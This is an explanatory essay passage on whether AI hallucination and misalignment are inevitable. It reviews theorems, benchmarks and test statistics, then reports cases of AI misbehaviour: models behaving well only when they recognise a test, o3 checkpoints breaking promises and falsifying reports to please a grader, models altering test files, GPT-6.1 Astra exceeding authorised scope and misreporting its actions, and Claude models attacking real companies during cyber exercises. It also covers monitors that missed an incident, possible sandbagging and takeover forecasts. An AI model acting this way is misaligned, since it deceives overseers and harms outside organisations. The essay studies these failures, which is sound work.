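The proof uses a diagonal argument, a relative of Turing's proof about halting. We number all the models and all the questions. Then we choose the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from the one model 1 gives, the answer to question 2 differs from the one model 2 gives, and so on. Here are three models whose answers are numbers, with each correct answer set one higher than the answer in bold:

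| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 3 | **3** | 8 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 0 | **5** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on down the list. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model, so more training does not help. If the correct answer to each question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that number, every model makes infinitely many errors. Model 3, for example, is wrong about question 3 and every question after it. The list can contain any collection of models that a program can enumerate, such as all those with polynomial running time, which covers the models in use today. Any other model can form a list on its own.

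The theorem shows that for any such list of models, there is some set of correct answers on which every model would make at least one mistake. Xu and colleagues apply it to real chatbots on the ground that their "formal world is a part of the real world". This application premise is doubtful, because the real world has one set of correct answers, and nothing in the proof shows that every model must get some of them wrong. Real facts, such as the capital of France, were not chosen to differ from what chatbots would say.

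They do name some real tasks that no fast model can complete. One is to list every string of *n* letters that uses only *a* and *b*. For *n* = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ such strings, far more than a chatbot could write out. But the chatbot can reply that the list is too long, without saying anything false.

By Xu and colleagues' definition, that reply is still a hallucination because it is not the one correct answer. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu, a different Xu, accepts that the theorems are valid but argues that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer. Bowen Xu adds that real questions and answers have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a model with enough data could in theory store every correct answer.

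Xu and colleagues allow two exceptions. The first is a model that never answers, and so never hallucinates. The second is a model that can look things up in a database or search engine, as many chatbots now do. The theorem covers only models that learn from examples of questions and answers, so it does not apply to such a model.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers that no computable model can fully match. But they also prove that, with enough good training data, the chance of a hallucination can be made as small as we like, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question.

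Both results can be true because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first twenty questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors. But the chance that a user asks one of those others is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Xu and colleagues count the questions a model gets wrong, while Suzuki and colleagues weight each question by how often people ask it.

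Their proof uses a very simple program, which memorises every example in its training data and gives a blank answer to anything else. Since people rarely ask extremely long questions, a large enough set of examples will include nearly all the questions users later ask. The proof holds only if every answer in the training data is acceptable and the examples come from the same distribution as the users' questions.

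The main practical obstacle is the amount of data. The proof requires more examples than there are possible inputs up to some chosen length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is huge, and they show that in the worst case no other method needs much less. They assume nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, and if the answers are unrelated, a model can only memorise them. Facts and language have a lot of structure, so real models need far less data, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much less.

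The result therefore shows that the diagonal argument does not imply a high error rate, but not that any developer can achieve a low one. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limits of computation. That seems right, though problems with the data or the algorithm may still be very hard to correct.

Whether a small probability is negligible also depends on how a system is used. Suzuki and colleagues point out that engineers who compress data routinely accept errors whose probability they can make as small as they like. But if people ask a chatbot a billion questions a day, a hallucination rate of one in a million still means a thousand hallucinations a day.

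### Facts that appear only once in the training data

Neither of these theorems predicts an error rate, but Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, proved one that does. It concerns pretraining, the first of two stages of training a chatbot, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The result is called a base model. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into a useful assistant, for example with human feedback.

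Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose we mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones and use a base model to sort them, classing a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that the share of the model's output that is false is at least about twice the share of statements it sorts wrongly.

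Base models make few spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones in its training data. To estimate how many are missing from that data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are the only sighting of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once estimates how often the model will encounter a fact that was not in its training data.

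With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate of a base model on facts of this kind is at least

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where

- *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once;
- *E* is the number of wrong answers available, which is 364 for a birthday (if it varies between questions, we take the smallest);
- *N* is the number of training examples;
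- δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, in a sense explained below.

The usual summary is that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, the model will get at least 20 per cent wrong. This is a good approximation only when there is a lot of data. The table gives the exact bound for *s* = 20 per cent and δ = 0.

| Training examples | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (the formula gives a negative number) |
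| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to this lower bound. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1 per cent, so the bound could not be much higher.

The 20 per cent is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose the training data contain 100 statements about birthdays, in which 20 people appear once each and eight famous people appear ten times each. Then *s* is 20 per cent, although 20 of the 28 people appear only once. The error rate also gives more weight to people who come up more often. A model can therefore answer most questions correctly even if it is wrong about most of the people.

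A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak version of this. We take all the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and define δ as the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the text it is learning to imitate. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the two frequencies differed, scaling the model's probabilities for these answers up or down would improve its predictions.

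Calibration also forces a base model to guess. Suppose the text always gives a date when it mentions somebody's birthday. A calibrated model will then also give dates for people it has never read about, and nearly all of these dates will be wrong. If it says "I don't know" about all these people instead, it avoids the errors but no longer matches the text. In our example, δ rises to about 0.2, and the formula then doesn't require any errors. So under the theorem a model can say "I don't know", but it can't both imitate such text well and be free of errors.

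Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They add that a model that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It could use a calculator and a database of fixed questions and answers, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Most people would have little use for such a system, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every language model must hallucinate.

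### What OpenAI concluded and what Computerworld reported

In its summary of the research, also called *Why language models hallucinate* (5 September 2025), OpenAI lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions and answers that they are not, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

Less than two weeks later, the trade publication Computerworld ran an article by Gyana Swain headlined *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws* (2025). In a passage that the data blog FlowingData quoted, Swain writes that the researchers identified three mathematical factors that "made hallucinations inevitable": information that rarely appears in the training data, tasks beyond a model's design, and problems that would take too long to compute.

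The paper does discuss all three as causes of error, but the headline and this passage omit the condition that the model is a calibrated base model and the option of declining to answer. That option also matters for the third factor. No feasible amount of computing will break a good cipher, but a chatbot can say that it cannot decrypt a message, and Kalai and colleagues count this as a valid answer.

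One sentence in OpenAI's summary might have encouraged the misreading by stating that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model will therefore always fail to answer some questions correctly, but it doesn't have to give false answers.

The claim has spread beyond the press to a guide from the library of the Illinois Institute of Technology, which says, "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable," and cites both the paper and Computerworld. The guide also advises readers to check facts when they use AI for research. This is good advice because current models often make mistakes, which would be true without any theorem.

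### How often models guess when they do not know

People use chatbots that have gone through post-training, so how often these hallucinate is a matter for measurement. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The questions cover business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. According to the firm's page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

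wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

It is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The table gives results from autumn 2026. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, and the other three come from the firm's tests in October. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

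| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 per cent does not mean that it gets 59 per cent of all questions wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, its rate is 12/20, or 60 per cent. A model that answers only 20 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 68 has a rate of 12/80, or 15 per cent, although both gave the same number of wrong answers and the first was far more useful.

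Something like this happens among real models. In the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. In September, by contrast, Artificial Analysis found the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent, in a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

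The rate also depends on how people run the model and which questions they ask. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 per cent at high effort and 4 per cent at medium effort. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores although the models had not changed. A rate measured on hard questions is also a poor guide to ordinary use, in which many questions are easy and some require a long essay instead of a single fact.

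Different measures can give very different hallucination rates for the same model, so readers who see only one could be misled. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of the model first gave a rate of 4.2 per cent and, later the same day, 2 per cent.

Despite these limits, the spread counts against the idea that a leading model has to guess whenever it doesn't know, since Gemini 4 Argon almost always declines or gives a partial answer. It also suggests that developers can change the rate quickly. According to Artificial Analysis, the rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the improvement came from guessing less.

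The same figures neither support nor weaken Xu and colleagues' theorem. Even a model that scored zero on the test would be wrong somewhere if the correct answers were the ones their proof constructs, and no score, not even 100 per cent, would make those answers more realistic. The figures also do not test the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved, because all four models have been through post-training. Testing it would require measuring a base model and counting the facts that appear only once in its training data.

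### What it costs to say "I don't know"

If a model can always avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, we need to know how many useful answers this would lose. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. It would probably have answered most of the questions it declined incorrectly. But it left more than half of the questions unanswered and answered about a quarter of the total incorrectly.

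Developers have had little reason to train models to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold for answering and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90 per cent, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

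To see what different thresholds cost, suppose that a model faces 100 questions. It is 95 per cent sure of its answer to 50 of them, 60 per cent sure of 30, and 10 per cent sure of 20, and these probabilities are accurate. On average, it will do as follows:

| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| every question | 67.5 | 32.5 | 0 |
| if it is more than 50% sure | 65.5 | 14.5 | 20 |
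| if it is more than 90% sure | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |

Declining the 20 hardest questions is worthwhile, since it avoids 18 wrong answers and loses only 2 right ones. Declining the next 30 avoids 12 wrong answers and loses 18 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is greater for a question about a drug dose than for one in a quiz. To be certain of giving no wrong answers, this model would have to decline all 100 questions. OpenAI is right that hallucinations are not inevitable, but a model that is never completely sure of anything can eliminate them only by declining every question.

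Other theorems suggest the trade-off is general. Kalai and colleagues cite work on models that learn a language from examples and then produce new sentences. For many kinds of language, any model that goes beyond its examples will either produce some invalid sentences or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Bowen Xu argues that this trade-off makes hallucination inevitable for any system that people use for open-ended tasks. Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In the first, a model contradicts its training data. Developers can correct these errors because the data contains finitely many facts. In the second, the model extends a pattern to a new case and gets it wrong. Under what Xu calls the closed-world assumption, new cases resemble the training data, and more data can make these errors rare. Suzuki and colleagues make this assumption. In an open world, the future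 may differ from the past, as it did for Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expected to be fed every morning because it always had been, until the farmer killed it. New tasks may also arise that nobody had in mind when the system was built.

According to Bowen Xu, having a second model check the first one's answers would not solve the problem, because the checker must also handle cases unlike those in its training. Declining every unfamiliar question would not solve it either, because we expect a model that has read "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" to work out 1\*2, even if it has never seen that question.

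The arithmetic example is weaker than it looks because the answer follows logically from the two statements, so a model could give it without any risk of being wrong. The argument is more convincing for questions that no stored fact settles, such as whether a new drug is safe to take with an old one. A model that answers many such questions cannot be guaranteed to be right every time, and one that refuses them all fails to do much of what people want from it. Bowen Xu acknowledges that human experts face the same problem.

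Even here, "inevitable" is too strong. Like Arvan's argument from infinitely many hidden rules, this one rules out a guarantee against errors but doesn't show how often they occur. That depends on how often people ask about things unlike the training data and how well the model recognises such questions, both of which can be measured.

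## What tests and incidents can show

A measured failure rate comes from a limited number of trials, but people usually want to know about all the untested uses. The simplest case is a system that has passed every trial so far.

### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no failures can rule out any *p* that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5 per cent, so the largest *p* that they cannot rule out satisfies

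(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If people use the system a million times a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 failures a day. Testers would need 3 million clean trials to lower the limit to one failure a day. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit only to about 0.16 per cent, because the limit would then be about 4.7, rather than 3, divided by the number of trials.

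The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but a clean record alone doesn't justify a stronger claim. The limit itself depends on conditions that real tests often break. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and the model always does the same thing in the same scenario. The testers then have only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3 per cent. If the trials are independent but the testers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

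The most serious problem arises when real use differs from the test. If 1 per cent of real uses are of a kind that the test left out, the system might fail in every one of them. That would add 10,000 failures a day to the original 1,000, and more trials of the old kind would not reduce the added failures.

A model may behave differently in tests and in real use simply because it can recognise a test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A language model may do something similar without being programmed to. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of the 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real, and the upper limit on its failure rate in such situations is 1 per cent. If it recognises every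 trial, the test sets no limit on that rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives some hand-picked examples. In one, GPT-5.5 had to choose between a coding style that users preferred and one that the grading program scored higher. The model thought the choice was a test and used the style users preferred.

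### An experiment on whose wishes a model follows

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, designed an experiment to get around this problem. The experiment concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope that the model learns to do what they intend. It might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave identically. Arvan's argument rests on this same difficulty, that different rules can fit the same observations.

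The researchers separated the two rules by changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. If *R* is the share of programs in which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

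*R*(grader wants double, users want single) − *R*(grader wants single, users want double).

If the first copy uses double quotation marks 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The choice doesn't affect whether the code works, so neither copy has a reason based on code quality to prefer one style.

The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. They also had to describe two parties who disagreed, because in early trials with only one party, models inferred that the others shared that party's taste. In that case, a model that switched to double quotation marks might have been trying to please users.

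To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

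The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training) of OpenAI's o3. The training run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint to cover three points of coding style, every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law) and both directions of disagreement.

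On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more. The gaps between other parties, such as users and European Union law, changed much less. If the later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have widened too. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the evidence was mixed on the other two.

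A disagreement about quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then was given a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per figure.

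| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With 300 runs, chance can shift a figure like 87 per cent by only about four points either way, so it does not explain the difference between the checkpoints. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the invented documents, so they did not teach it to deceive the supervisor. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though in that copy's documents OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

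Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests by altering the test files. On one set of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The main limit is that the evidence about training over time comes from one run of one family of models. The tasks were mostly short and simple, whereas the researchers worry most about long projects such as automated AI research. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates of promise-breaking don't show how often a finished product would break promises. Training a model on documents could also have changed more than its beliefs about the grader. Because the researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked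 reliably, a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the method failed.

Within those limits, the experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning to improve a model's abilities, as OpenAI used it here, can make the model's honesty depend on who is grading it. That is a reason to think it more likely that present training methods, without effective countermeasures, will produce misaligned models. It cannot show that alignment is impossible, because the failure of some designs doesn't rule out the success of another. The gap at the early checkpoint was about a fifth of the gap at the late one, so the tendency depends on how, and how much, developers train the model, both of which they could change.

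Removing the tendency may still be hard. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants receives the same reward as an aligned model, so training has nothing to penalise. This obstacle resembles the proofs about indistinguishable explanations, but it applies only to training that relies on that reward, and the experiment distinguished the two kinds of model by other means.

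### A cancelled model and two readings of it

The experiment used models that OpenAI had no plans to sell in that form, but a few months later test results led the company to withhold a model it had planned to sell. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The launch had been due in October, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

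Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned staying within the scope that users had authorised, and the other reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These faults are worse together, because a user who receives a false report is less likely to notice that the model overstepped.

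The cancellation could be evidence that alignment is failing, because a leading company with strong commercial reasons to succeed trained a model that was more capable than its predecessor but also more deceptive. It could equally be evidence that the checks work, because the company looked for deception, found it and cancelled the launch. OpenAI had already described a check of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

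Both readings can be true, because one is about training and the other about inspection. They lead to different expectations about the models that did reach the public, though, and a single cancellation says very little about those. Imagine two companies that each train ten models:

| | Badly misaligned models | Share that the checks catch | Expected cancellations | Expected misaligned releases |
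|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Company B | 5 | 20% | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Company B releases forty times as many misaligned models as company A, but an outsider who counts cancellations would see about one at each company.

Judging a safety check requires knowing how often it misses faults. Researchers can estimate this by planting faults, as Højmark and colleagues did when they trained models to please a known party and then tested whether their method identified that party. A check that finds 18 of 20 planted faults deserves more confidence than one that finds 4, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. If users keep discovering serious deception in models after release, the checks those models passed are weak, even if the company cancels many other launches.

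A later model's success on the same two evaluations would be weaker evidence than it seems, because developers might have taught the model to pass by training it on very similar situations instead of correcting the underlying problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Testing the model on evaluations that the developers had never seen would help to show which had happened.

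Outsiders can rarely make any of these comparisons, because the company holds the results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not make that decision. This objection is political, but leaving the decision to the company also has a practical drawback. If nobody outside OpenAI knows how bad a model has to be before the company cancels it, outsiders can learn much less from its decision to release the next one.

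### Incidents that the checks had not predicted

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope.

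The four incidents comprised seven test runs. In July, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete a task. It also regretted using what Claude said to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

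Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments. It restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from points partway through the run and gave it clearer signs that it was dealing with real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had been honestly mistaken about its surroundings, it should have stopped sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, this model, by contrast, went ahead much less often.

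Reruns also made the one encouraging case less reassuring. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that these were isolated incidents and "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". In one of them, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped without prompting. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same incident, it continued the attack in most reruns. The good outcome may have been luck, and nobody could have known that from the incident alone.

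As with the cancelled model, one can blame the incidents on either the models or the precautions around them. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect its public products. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both operational security and the models' alignment.

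In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). No configuration error was involved, so one cannot fully explain the model's behaviour, although better isolation would still have prevented the harm.

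The same test shows how much a failure rate depends on the denominator. Nine in 43 is about 21 per cent. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Both fractions are correct, but most of the 481 million transcripts did not involve attacking a computer over the open internet, so the smaller fraction is of little use for planning another exercise like the institute's. The larger one exaggerates the risk of using Claude for an ordinary task such as editing a letter.

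A search that finds no further incidents does not prove that there are none. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set that had internet access, which contained the fourth incident. The second search used Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler filter had flagged, so it could have missed incidents that the filter did not flag or that Claude did not recognize.

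Anthropic also measured how well its defences would have worked, which is evidence the GPT-6.1 Astra case lacks. The cybersecurity filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. The two layers of defence were therefore not independent, since the monitors failed in the case where the model's own reasoning was most misleading.

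In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30 per cent of the time. This drop suggests improvement and is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can do nothing about the problem. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. It remains uncertain whether they would take such actions in a real system, and nobody can safely test this.

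### Low risk without alignment

Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that Claude had concealed its actions or pursued goals beyond the assigned exercises, and nothing catastrophic happened. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

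METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's rating of the risk as "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A "low" rating is weak evidence of safety if the same methods would probably produce that rating for a dangerous model too.

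The reason for a low rating matters because several things have to go wrong together before a model causes a catastrophe. It must attempt something harmful, be capable of it, and meet nobody who stops it. The risk is the product of the three probabilities, where each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. These invented figures show two ways of reaching the same risk:

| | Attempts serious harm | Is capable of it | Nobody stops it | Risk |
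|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, poorly aligned | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.005% |
| Strong model, well aligned | 0.01% | 100% | 50% | 0.005% |
| Strong successor to the weak model, no better aligned | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |

The first two models are equally safe today, and their records would probably look the same. If the weak model's successor is strong but no better aligned, the risk rises a thousandfold.

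Capability tests and a record free of disasters may be enough to show that a model has been safe so far. They would not show that it is aligned, since a model incapable of causing a catastrophe will not cause one, whatever its aims. Evidence of alignment has to come from situations in which the model could do harm, has some reason to, and doesn't believe it is being tested. Such situations are hard to create, and making them more convincing may also make them more dangerous.

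Evidence about capability depends partly on alignment. A model with bad aims might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, so Anthropic's case includes the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The case also lists as a limitation the possibility that this claim is wrong.

Anthropic offers four lines of support for the stronger claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the models' particular training, and an assessment of their behaviour. If each line independently cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, the four together would cut them to one eighty-first. But the four might provide little more evidence than one if they all depended on tests that a model could recognise. The incidents give some reason to worry about this, because the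 audits that had found nothing so severe in earlier models had also failed to predict what Claude Mythos 5 would do.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their own review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents. That investigation could provide better evidence about alignment than a second reading of the company's argument.

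A safety judgement that relies on limited capabilities also has to be renewed with each new model. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025, it argued that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", as quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A year later, Anthropic's models were far more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But it also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, which could make the next models more capable sooner.

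## Forecasts that safety will not be achieved in time

The gravest warnings about alignment concern models that nobody can test yet because they don't exist. The best known comes from Yudkowsky, who in 2022 published a list of about forty reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He meant it as a forecast of what people will manage in the time they have, though it can read like a list of impossibilities.

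### One attempt or unlimited retries

Yudkowsky thinks ordinary science could overcome every difficulty on his list if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky compares the ideas missing from alignment to a small improvement in neural networks. During training, a correction signal passes backwards through a network's layers, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of a curve. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. After ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal to at most a millionth of its size. Replacing the sigmoid with max(*x*, 0), which has a slope of 1 for every positive *x*, avoids much of this shrinkage. The change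 takes one line of code, but researchers needed decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects that alignment has similar fixes and that people will find them too late.

Retries can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Suppose that each attempt to align a superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that every attempt fails is 70 per cent with one attempt and about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) with ten.

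Yudkowsky argues that people will get only one chance at what he calls the "first critical try", the first time somebody runs a system capable of killing everyone if its aims are wrong. If that try fails, nobody is left to learn from it. He also sees a time limit, because chips and knowledge spread. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

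His case rests on about six premises:

| Premise | Kind of claim | Evidence that would weaken it |
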